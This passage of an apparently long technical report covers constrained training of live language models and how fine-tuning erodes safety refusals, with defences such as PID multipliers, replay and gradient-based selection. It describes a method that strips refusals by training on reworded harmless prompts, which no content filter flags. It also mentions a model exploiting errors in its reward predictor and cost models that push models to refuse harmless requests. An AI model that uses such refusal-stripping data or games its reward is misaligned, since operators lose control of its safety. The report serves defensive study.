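| 28 | 1.63 | 0.41 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 1.94 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

With the usual method, the penalty lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost throughout. At step 8 the cost has fallen to the limit, but the penalty is at its highest and pushes the cost much further down. At step 24 the cost has risen back to the limit, but the penalty is at its lowest, and the cost overshoots.

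The swings also grow. If *a* = *x* − 1 and *b* = *w* − 1, one step turns *a*² + *b*² into (*a* − 0.2*b*)² + (*b* + 0.2*a*)², which is 1.04 times as large, so the distance from balance grows by about 2% a step and 87% a cycle. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.1, a cycle takes 63 steps instead of 32, and the distance still grows by 37% a cycle. If each step were one of Composer's five-hour releases, the second spell above the limit in the original example would last about 80 hours, and people would be using every version released in that time.

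Real training often swings less than the toy example. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) builds on an older analysis in which the method behaves like a weight on a spring. Curvature, for example when each further unit of cost brings less reward than the last, acts as friction. With enough friction, the swings die out and the system settles at the limit. The toy example has no curvature and therefore no friction. But even a system that settles breaks its limit on the way, and Stooke and colleagues point out that earlier convergence proofs relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy. A slow multiplier allows many versions of the policy to violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

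### Damping the swings

Engineers know this pattern from thermostats and cruise controls. A controller that acts only on the running total of past errors uses integral control, and a lag of a quarter-cycle is typical of a badly tuned one. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with the standard industrial remedy, a PID controller, which sets the penalty from three terms:

λ = max(0, *K_P*Δ + *K_I*I + *K_D*∂).

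- Δ is the current excess, *J_C* − *d*. This proportional term responds at once and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit.
- I is the running total of the excess, kept at or above zero. The integral term is the old multiplier, and the method still needs it to remove any violation that persists.
- ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

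The damped columns of the toy table use *K_I* = 0.2 and *K_P* = 1. The extra (*x* − 1) term shrinks the swings by about 8% a step, because the penalty now drops as soon as the cost does.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards. The hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so reward and safety conflict. The usual method overshot or oscillated in most environments. With a four-legged, twelve-jointed robot, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200, while reward stayed good. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human monitor more time to step in.

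A simpler fix is to raise *K_I* so that the old multiplier moves faster. This also removed the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between its extremes and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term gave a better trade-off across a wide range of *K_I* in all four environments used to compare total violations. Each result is an average of four runs.

Later papers are less favorable to PID control. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that it has no theoretical guarantee and often fails to beat the plain update in practice. *CSPO* (2026) notes that it also adds settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, with PID and the plain update as special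 cases. It too was tested only in simulation. PID control is probably worth trying because it needs only a few lines of code, but gains on simulated robots may not carry over to a chatbot.

Tuning also depends on the scale of the reward. If an operator multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct penalty is ten times larger, and the same controller acts as if its settings were ten times smaller. The reward scale can also change gradually as a model learns. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost's influence at each step by the ratio of the reward and cost gradients, which made the learning curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

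A controller can't respond to a violation until someone measures it. If the damped toy method receives each cost measurement five steps late, which is about a day at Composer's pace, its swings grow by about 5% a step instead of shrinking. So an operator can't use this kind of control on harms that take weeks to appear, unless a faster measurement predicts them or the model changes much more slowly.

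### Counting violations without letting them cancel

Much of the theory on this method has used a measure that hides the swings. Over *K* rounds of learning, with policy πₖ in round *k*, the weak violation is the plain sum

Σ (*J_C*(πₖ) − *d*).

A round below the limit contributes a negative number and cancels an equal breach elsewhere. The strong violation adds up only the breaches:

Σ max(0, *J_C*(πₖ) − *d*).

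In the first 32 steps of the toy example, the usual method's breaches add up to 7.1 and its margins below the limit add up to 6.9, so its weak violation is only 0.16 and its average cost is 1.005. The damped method's weak violation is also close to zero, but its strong violation is 1.9, compared with 7.1 for the usual method. Someone who saw only the weak figures would think the two methods were equally safe.

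Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone that crashes into a wall in one round and flies too cautiously in the next. They note that a system can be unsafe every second round and still have zero weak violation, because that measure lets caution in one round offset a breach in another. In their simulation of a random problem with five states and five actions, the usual method kept breaking its limit for as long as they ran it, although its average error went to zero.

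Müller and colleagues add two regularising terms to the Lagrangian, both of which have a damping effect. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, which prevents extreme updates. The other makes the multiplier leak, shrinking it slightly at every step so that old violations gradually stop counting. With the leak, however, a steady penalty requires a steady violation. In the toy example, a leak of strength τ would move the balance point from a cost of 1 to a cost of 1 + τ. Müller and colleagues therefore use weaker regularisation the longer they plan to train, and suggest aiming slightly below the limit if it must hold strictly.

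Müller and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate shared by the policy and the multiplier made the usual method swing faster but didn't change the size of the swings. Stooke and colleagues got smaller swings by raising only the multiplier's rate. These results are compatible. In the toy example, when the penalty starts too low by a given amount, the size of the cost swings is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the policy's rate to the multiplier's, so raising both rates by the same factor leaves the swings as large as before.

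Müller and colleagues used regularisation to prove the first guarantee of its kind for this family of methods. Over *K* rounds, the strong violation grows no faster than *K*^0.93, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since this is slower than *K*, the average breach per round goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds with a breach above any fixed size. But the bound shrinks so slowly that halving the average breach it allows takes about 20,000 times as many rounds.

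Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, improved the rate to the square root of the number of rounds. Their method sets each multiplier to zero if an optimistic estimate puts the policy within the limit, and to one large value otherwise. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combined regularisation with a safety margin that starts wide and narrows as the system learns. Their bound on the total strong violation hardly grows with the number of rounds, and their guarantees cover the final policy as well as the whole run. They also list an intermediate result by Kitamura and colleagues from 2024.

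The next table shows how far each bound on the average breach falls in a year, if each five-hourly release counts as one round (1,752 rounds a year). The constants in front of the bounds differ, so the percentages compare how fast the bounds fall, not the actual level of safety.

| Result | Strong violation over *T* rounds | Average bound after a year, relative to its constant | Guarantee for the final version |
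|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | *T*^0.93 | 59% | Yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues | *T*^(6/7) | 34% | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | *T*^(1/2) | 2.4% | No |
| Zuo and colleagues | Nearly constant | 0.06% | Yes |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because a constant can be very large. The proof by Zuo and colleagues allows the worst possible violation throughout an initial period whose length grows at least with the ninth power of the number of steps in a task. The theoretical margin was also so large that they multiplied it by 0.00001 in their experiments. Violation stayed close to zero in those tests, which had 20 states and five actions, but the reduced margin meant that the method they tested was not quite the one the theorem covers.

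All these results assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and the formulas for their settings depend on how far below it that policy stays, which an operator of a language model would have to estimate. The proofs also rely on separate counts for every situation the system can meet, which works for a small grid but not for conversation. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee for the final policy to much larger problems, provided that a compact set of features describes them well. It also improves the result for small problems, where halving the permitted error now multiplies the required number of rounds by 64 instead of about 16,000.

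### Learning without breaking the limit at all

Even the best of these bounds allows some violation because, as Müller and colleagues put it, a system that starts with no knowledge can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Avoiding all violations therefore requires prior knowledge.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that one strictly safe policy, known from the start, is enough. Their method works in two phases:

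1. The system runs the safe policy and gathers data. It makes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost, meaning the measured cost plus an allowance for everything still uncertain. It continues until this estimate falls below the midpoint between the safe policy's true cost and the limit. For a safe policy at 0.5% and a limit of 1%, the midpoint is 0.75%.
2. From then on, the system considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. Uncertainty counts against a policy on safety and in its favour on usefulness, so the system explores only where it is already confident of staying safe.

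The operator can make the probability that no round breaks the limit as high as they choose. In exchange, the system loses some reward, and this loss grows in inverse proportion to how far the safe policy stays below the limit. If the system knows only that a safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays, Liu, Zhou and colleagues' method can still keep the total violation below a constant. This guarantee is weak, however, because rounds under the limit can cancel out rounds over it.

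For a deployed model, the obvious choice for the known safe policy is the reference version. The first phase would then involve running the tested version and collecting data before allowing any change, much as a careful operator would do anyway. The second phase is much harder to copy because its estimates come from counting how often the system has tried each action in each situation, and a chatbot almost never encounters the same situation twice.

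### Language models and the version that users get

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the multiplier method to language models. It trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm, then adjusts λ as the language model learns.

The standard guarantee for such methods covers only the average over all checkpoints. Suppose the limit is 1 and training produced 1,000 checkpoints, half with a cost of 0 and half with a cost of 2. Picking a checkpoint at random for each conversation would meet the limit, with an average cost of 1. In practice, though, the operator releases the last checkpoint, whose cost may be 0 or 2. Averaging the checkpoints' weights wouldn't solve this, because the cost of the averaged network needn't equal the average of their costs.

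*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) addresses this gap. It shows that the usual updates can spiral away from balance even in the simplest problems, by the same algebra as in the toy example above. Its optimistic method first predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then uses that prediction to update them from their old starting point. In the version run on a language model, the multiplier's step uses 2*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁, where *g* is the slope that the usual step would follow. If the violation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the step treats it as 0.1, so the penalty stops rising sooner. Over many steps, these terms add up to the usual running total plus one extra copy of the latest violation, which is effectively a proportional term applied to the logarithm of λ.

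They prove that the final version approaches the best policy within the limit, with the bound on the remaining error multiplied at each step by a constant ρ that is less than 1. This assumes that training can give the answers any probabilities. A real network makes some error at every update, so the final version is only guaranteed to come within a certain distance of the optimum. The errors can accumulate by a factor of up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 if ρ is 0.99. The distance also depends on the smallest probability the model gives any permitted answer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the guarantee is probably too loose to be of much use for a real chatbot.

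Li and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and earned a competitive reward, while the usual method ended up less safe. However, they had deliberately chosen large step sizes that would make the usual method unstable. The experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings better, but not how the two methods would compare if the usual one were well tuned. They also scored the results with learned reward and safety models rather than human judges.

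For a system that learns in use, a guarantee about the final version isn't enough either. A developer who trains in private can discard the bad checkpoints and release a good one, but in a loop like Cursor's, users work with each released checkpoint in turn, and there is no final one. The strong violation is the right measure here because it counts every breach that users encounter. No comparable bound on it exists for language models.

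### Fixed penalties

Another way to avoid oscillation is to stop adjusting the penalty. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed λ that applies only above the limit:

maximise *J_R*(π) − λ max(0, *J_C*(π) − *d*).

This penalty differs from a fixed weight in the ordinary Lagrangian, which also rewards the model for going further below the limit than necessary. If average rewards lie between 0 and *R*, and λ is at least *R*/ε, then breaking the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty greater than *R*, which exceeds any possible gain in reward. So the best policy under this penalty breaks the limit by at most ε, and it earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit.

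The theorem applies to the exact optimum, which training a neural network doesn't reach. It can also require a huge penalty λ, at least 1,000 when rewards go up to 10 and the tolerance is 0.01. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using *R*, so the proof doesn't cover the model they trained, despite the word "certifiable".

The toy example shows the drawback of a large penalty. The cost climbs by 0.2 a step when it is below the limit and, with a fixed penalty of 5, drops by 0.8 a step when it is above. Starting from 0.95, it goes to 1.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 and back to 0.95, so it breaks the limit one step in five and stays well below the limit for much of the cycle. With a penalty of 2, it alternates between 0.95 and 1.15, breaking the limit every second step. Unlike the swings under the usual multiplier, these never grow, but they last as long as the step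 size stays the same.

Human judges compared the new model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new model on 677 prompts and Safe RLHF on 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, the split was 602 to 503, with 67 ties. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but Pandit and colleagues judged these answers with their own cost model, which they had also used to train the new model. They had changed both the cost model and the form of the penalty, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

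### The cost model, the average and the users

Each of these methods limits a measured cost, which can be too high or too low. Safe RLHF's cost model learned largely from comparisons between pairs of answers. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels, and a harmless answer may get a bad score merely because it was compared with an even milder one. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model gave a score of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to an answer that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith. It rated only 230 of 1,000 answers from their own model as safe. A penalty based on such scores would teach a model to refuse or evade harmless requests.

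Their replacement cost model learned from labels alone and passed 898 of the same answers. Human experts judged 56 of those unsafe, or about 6%. An operator who used this cost model to enforce a 1% ceiling on harmful answers could appear to meet it while users received several times that many. The figures show no sign that training made this worse by steering the model towards whatever the cost model misses, although Meta's model did learn to exploit errors in the prediction of hearts. Safe RLHF's model had never trained against the new cost model, yet the experts rejected a larger share of its answers that the cost model passed, 72 of 786 or about 9%. But the two models probably differed in how many unsafe answers they gave to begin with, and one round of training is weak evidence about a loop that runs for months.

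The limit also applies to an average over prompts. As with averages over users, this average can stay just under the limit even when a few prompts have a very high violation rate, and a single multiplier then does not rise.

Zhang and colleagues try to hold the limit in every situation separately. This requires a multiplier for each situation, so they train a second neural network to supply them. The oscillations then become harder to control, because an overshoot in one situation spreads to similar ones and the network can lose penalties that are still needed. To steady the training, they add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and train the network towards a calculated target. This worked better than other methods on their benchmarks, which don't include language models. A safeguard that needs less computation is to limit the share of prompts on which an update makes the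 model worse, which is a way of protecting earlier safety training.

Finally, nearly all of the guarantees assume that users stay the same. Zuo and colleagues, for example, require rewards and costs to come from fixed distributions. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains why the usual proof fails if rewards change between rounds. The proof compares every version with a single best policy, but the best policy changes when rewards do. The paper proves bounds for one class of problems with a different proof, but in a live product, both what users reward and what harms them can change.

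In the toy example, suppose a new group of users arrives and the pull of the reward on *x* rises from 1 to 1.5. The penalty must then rise by 0.5 as well. It rises by 0.2 for each unit of cost above the target, so the excess, minus any shortfall from steps below the target, must add up to 2.5 before the system is in balance again. The proportional term doesn't reduce this total, but it limits the peak cost to 0.31 above the target. An operator who had set the target at 0.65 instead of 1 would get through the change without breaking the limit, but would give up about a third of the reward in the meantime.

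## Keeping weight updates from erasing earlier safety training

A cost limit restrains training only on prompts where someone measures the cost. A company that trains a coding assistant on programmers' ordinary work gets almost no cost measurements for requests for malware or weapons, because the data contains hardly any. The training can still change how the assistant answers such requests, since the same weights produce all its answers.

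Researchers have studied this mostly through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues replicated the finding on the Mistral 7B family in 2025. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) describes that replication and reports the same effect in models that learn several tasks in a row, which is closer to the situation of a deployed system.

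### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Training a model on coding tasks can cause catastrophic forgetting of its safety training, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Training moves each weight in whatever direction improves the code, and if that weight also contributes to refusals, they change as a side effect.

Refusals seem to be especially easy to forget because they depend so heavily on their first few words. Safety training teaches a model to open its answer to a harmful request with something like "I can't", and the rest of the refusal follows from that. In 2025, Qi and colleagues attributed the fragility of safety training to this reliance on the opening tokens. Suppose a model chooses between "I can't" and "Here is", and its internal score for "I can't" is 3 points higher. By the same formula that relates answer scores to raters'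 choices, the model refuses about 95% of the time. Answers to coding or maths questions go straight to the content, so training on them makes openings like "Here is" more likely. If the 3-point lead disappears, the model refuses only half the time, even though it may still be able to write a refusal as well as before.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct cause. They rewrote harmless instructions so that a model tended to refuse them, then trained the model to give the original, harmless answers. The model also learned to answer harmful requests, though it had seen none in training. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 1% to 94%. A content filter flagged none of the training examples, and the model's refusal rate on ordinary instructions hardly changed, rising from 3.0% to 3.5%.

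The effect depended on the model refusing many of the examples at first and on the lack of a simple cue to set those examples apart. When an obvious cue marked them, the model apparently learned to ignore the cue instead of refusing less in general, and after training it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. Without the cue, it failed to refuse 69%, although it had initially refused about as many of the examples in both cases.

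Live systems probably collect this kind of data unintentionally whenever users object to a refusal and the operator trains on their corrections. These corrections would normally be a small part of the data, but they would make up most of it in an update meant specifically to fix excessive refusals, so that kind of update deserves extra suspicion.

### When the loss appears and whether it recovers

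Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers tried all six possible orders of the tasks. After each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. Before any of this training, the attack success rate (the share of requests that received a harmful answer) was 52.1% for Mistral, which had weak safeguards, and 5.8% for Llama.

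| Order of tasks | Mistral after 1st, % | 2nd | 3rd | Llama after 1st, % | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
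| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

Averaged over the six orders, the first task accounted for about 73% of Mistral's final rise in attack success rate and 63% of Llama's. No model returned to its starting rate at any checkpoint. The rate fell in 8 of the 24 later steps, but five of those falls were smaller than three points, which is within the noise of a test this size. The other three, of 9 to 15 points, all happened when code was the last task. Recovery therefore seems to depend on what the model learns next, so an operator can't count on it happening with time.

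The order of updates also matters because a dataset that proved nearly harmless in one update may do much more damage in a later one, so an operator can't clear it once and reuse it freely. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when it came first, but the two orders that ended with science questions finished at 47.7% on average. The loss of safety didn't require varied data, since three successive batches of code alone raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

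These checkpoints are hundreds of training steps apart. Wang and colleagues measured safety more often, on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, for up to 1,000 steps of four examples each. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, and found three patterns:

- Harmless examples with an obvious cue at the end caused an early rise that had largely disappeared by step 300. This is a transient in the strict sense.
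- When the rewritten examples without such a cue were only part of the data, the rate spiked and then partly recovered. It ended at 11% to 15% when they made up between a tenth and half of the data, and at 30% when they made up 70%.
- When they made up nine tenths or all of the data, the loss lasted. The rate was still 72% and 94% respectively at step 1,000.

The 94% somewhat overstates the danger, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker. A judge model gave that version's answers an average score of 2.47 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

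Ordinary instruction data, with no rewriting, left the rate at just 4% after 1,000 steps. This appears to conflict with the table, but the experiments used different data. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 general questions with chatbot-style answers, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used up to 15,000 examples of narrow tasks. The kind of data alone can make a large difference. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one Llama 2 model on 5,000 maths problems and, separately, on 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. The attack success rate was 66.0% after the maths and 6.2% after the reviews. Harmless data therefore doesn't always erode safety, and operators have to measure the effect of their own data.

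This evidence comes from experiments on small open models, not from live products. The models were trained on fixed sets of correct answers rather than on users' reactions to the models' own answers. A loop like Cursor's trains a model on answers it has just written, which are closer to what it already tends to write than answers from another source would be. Such training may weaken earlier safety training less, although in experiments, models trained on their own output have also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. But a live loop may also give users a version of the model from the peak of a spike.

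### Choosing which examples to train on

Preventing the loss takes the least effort before an example enters the training data. Content filters catch openly harmful material, but they would have passed all of Wang and colleagues' examples. An operator could also count how often the current model refuses a prompt that the training data answers, which takes only one response per prompt. In a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the answers the same and varied only the wording of the instructions. As the share of examples the model initially refused rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. They didn't test refusal counts as a filter, and a count wouldn't show whether an obvious cue limits the damage.

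A more thorough method scores every example by how hard it would push the weights. The gradient of an example's loss gives the direction and strength of that push, and its length, *G*ᵢ, is a single number that can be compared across examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, apply it to each batch as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example and discard those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
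2. Compute *G*ᵢ for the remaining examples.
3. Train only on the examples whose *G*ᵢ is closest to the median, keeping a number equal to 20% of the original batch.

The examples with the largest gradients tended to require very short answers, such as a category label, where a chatbot would normally write a few sentences. Training on them moved the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. In a first test on a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5 7B began with an attack success rate of 2.1%. The rate rose to 18.4% after training on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, compared with 12.7% after training on a random 20% and 5.8% after training on the 20% nearest the median.

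Bach and colleagues then trained three models on four tasks in sequence. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the checkpoints.

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Selection near the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

As the random column shows, training on less data helps somewhat by itself, and the rest of the gain comes from choosing the right examples. Capping the size of every gradient helped little, leaving the attack success rate at 31.2% on Qwen2.5. Selection took 51% more compute. Average task performance rose by about two to four points on the Qwen models and didn't change on Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered the attack success rate further, to 3.0% on Qwen3, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

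These averages can hide one bad stage, just as an average violation rate over several weeks can hide one bad week. The Llama figure of 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the four stages. At least one stage must therefore have been much worse than the average.

The filter might also remove the examples the operator most wants the model to learn from. An example has a large gradient when the model's usual answer is far from the desired one, which can happen because the model is badly wrong. If users keep correcting the same serious mistake, their corrections could have some of the largest gradients in the batch and so be removed. Nobody seems to have tested the method on user feedback, where this conflict would appear.

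### Replaying safety examples

Selection only slows forgetting. Replay counteracts it by mixing stored safety examples into every round of training. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, while others pair a harmless request that sounds dangerous with a helpful answer, so the model doesn't learn to refuse every suspicious request.

Replay can mean two different things. The operator can train the model to give the stored answers, or train it to match the reference version, by comparing the scores that both models assign to each possible next token. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested these separately and together with the loss

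*L* = *L*_task + β*L*_answers + α*L*_match,

where *L*_answers is the usual training loss on the stored answers and *L*_match is the average squared difference between the two models' scores. Setting α or β to zero switches off one part. They added 500 stored examples to the 5,000 for each task. The next table gives averages for three task orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of deliberately difficult harmless requests that the final model turned down.

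| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the reference version | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on stored answers nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed under any of the methods, so an operator who checked only task performance wouldn't notice the extra refusals. In two task orders, reducing the share of harmful requests in the stored examples from 70% to 50% lowered Mistral's refusals of difficult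 harmless requests by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

Matching suits an operator better if they have thoroughly tested the reference version and want to keep its behaviour. It prevents drift in both directions, whereas stored answers can replace one kind of drift with another. But matching also preserves the reference version's faults, including Mistral's tendency to answer about half of all harmful requests. An operator with a model like that should repair it before release, when there is time to test the result.

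Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also checked whether safety could be tracked from a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. They measured how closely each final version's direction matched the original on a scale where 1 means identical. Mistral scored 0.737 after training on tasks only and 0.718 after training with stored answers. Despite these similar scores, the version trained on tasks only gave harmful answers to 69.6% of the harmful requests, while the version trained with stored answers did so for 1.0%.

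Replay worked well in one-off fine-tuning too. Alssum and colleagues trained their Llama 2 model to match its safety-trained version on just 250 stored examples, which cut attack success after the maths training from 66.0% to 0.5%. The model solved 22.0% of the maths problems, compared with 24.8% without replay. When a tenth of the training data was openly harmful, replay still held attack success to 2.3%, and with only 50 stored examples the rate was 3.5%. With this harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 1.3%. They didn't measure such refusals after training on harmless data alone.

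Replay protects only behaviour like that in the stored examples. It reduces forgetting but does little when the reward itself favours harm, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments with added safety data. An operator with a faulty reward signal also has to fix that signal.

### Penalising changes to important weights

An operator who doesn't want to keep safety examples in every batch can try to protect the weights themselves. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, first estimates how sensitive the model's safety behaviour is to each weight. Training then adds the penalty

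(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the weight's value after safety training, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the overall strength. Moving a weight with an importance of 100 costs as much as moving a weight with an importance of 1 ten times as far. The operator needs safety data once, to estimate *F*, and can then discard it.

The penalty has been much less reliable than replay. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, attack success after maths training was still 44.8% with the penalty. After training on code, the penalty lowered attack success from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model then solved only 8.5% of the coding problems, compared with 20.7% without it. Bach and colleagues found that the penalty roughly halved attack success on Qwen2.5, to 17.4%, but made little difference on the other two models. On Llama 3.1, it lowered attack success from 44.2% to 40.2% on one set of harmful requests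 and raised it from 27.8% to 31.0% on another.

One likely reason is that the penalty treats each weight separately, while a refusal depends on many weights acting together. An increase in one weight might offset a decrease in another and leave refusals intact, but small changes to many "unimportant" weights might add up and weaken them. The estimate of each weight's importance is also based on the model's starting weights, so it becomes less accurate as the weights change.

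Bach and colleagues tried penalising the difference between the new model's answers and the original model's, but this gave almost no protection. SafeLoRA's main attraction is that it requires no retraining. It takes a finished update and projects parts of it onto the directions in which earlier instruction and safety training had moved the weights. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it after each task, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but Llama's refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, the attack success rate on Mistral rose slightly. A stricter setting brought Mistral's rate close to its original level in one task order, so the method needs tuning for each model.

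### Limiting how many prompts get worse

Researchers usually judge replay and penalties by their average effect on safety, which can hide a badly affected group just as an average violation rate can. Suppose an operator keeps 1,000 safety prompts, each with the answer the model ought to give. For prompt *i*, the loss of safety is

Δᵢ = log *p*_old(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) − log *p*_new(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *p* is the probability that the old or new version gives the right answer *y*ᵢ to prompt *x*ᵢ. The operator accepts an update if the average of Δ is at most 0.1. Now an update leaves 940 prompts unchanged but makes the right answer five times less likely on all 60 prompts about self-harm. Each of those has a Δ of log 5, or about 1.61, so the average over the whole set is 0.097 and the update passes. If the other prompts had improved slightly, the average would look better still.

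Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts that got worse by more than a threshold τ:

(number of prompts with Δᵢ > τ) / *n* ≤ α.

With τ at 0.1 and α at 5%, the update in the example fails, because 6% of the prompts exceed the threshold. But if only 40 prompts had been affected, the update would pass no matter how badly the model answered them. An operator who cares about a small group of prompts needs a separate limit for that group.

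Training can't easily use a count because it jumps between whole numbers. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each prompt's contribution with max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ)), which is at least 1 whenever the prompt exceeds the threshold. Keeping the average below α therefore keeps the share below α. With their main settings, β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the expression becomes 10Δᵢ for prompts that got worse and 0 for all others. The method as tested thus keeps the average worsening below 0.005, counting improvements as zero so that they can't offset damage to other prompts. It resembles the strong violation measure, but applies across prompts instead of rounds. It is also much stricter than the chance constraint and would reject the update that harmed only 40 prompts.

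At each training step, the method computes the ordinary update direction and checks whether following it would use up the remaining safety margin too quickly. If so, it subtracts just enough of the direction that harms safety. Recalculating this correction each time avoids the lag of a Lagrange multiplier.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the constraint on data that was 5% to 50% openly harmful. With half the data poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5 4B on a sentiment task raised the share of harmful answers from 35.0% to 54.6%, while the constrained version ended at 34.0% with nearly the same accuracy on the task. On maths, the share was 36.0% with the constraint and 63.7% without it. But the constrained model solved only 26.7% of the problems, up from 17.0% before training, while the unconstrained version solved 63.3%. Like matching, the method only preserves a model's existing level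 of safety. Llama 3.1's share of harmful answers was 78.6% before constrained training on the sentiment task and 77.6% afterward.

The constraint roughly doubles the time per training step. Its guarantee requires exact gradients over the whole safety set. Real training estimates them from small batches, and the noise can push a model over the limit. The experiments didn't test entirely harmless data, where a much lighter correction might be enough and might reduce maths performance less.

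### Staying inside a region certified as safe

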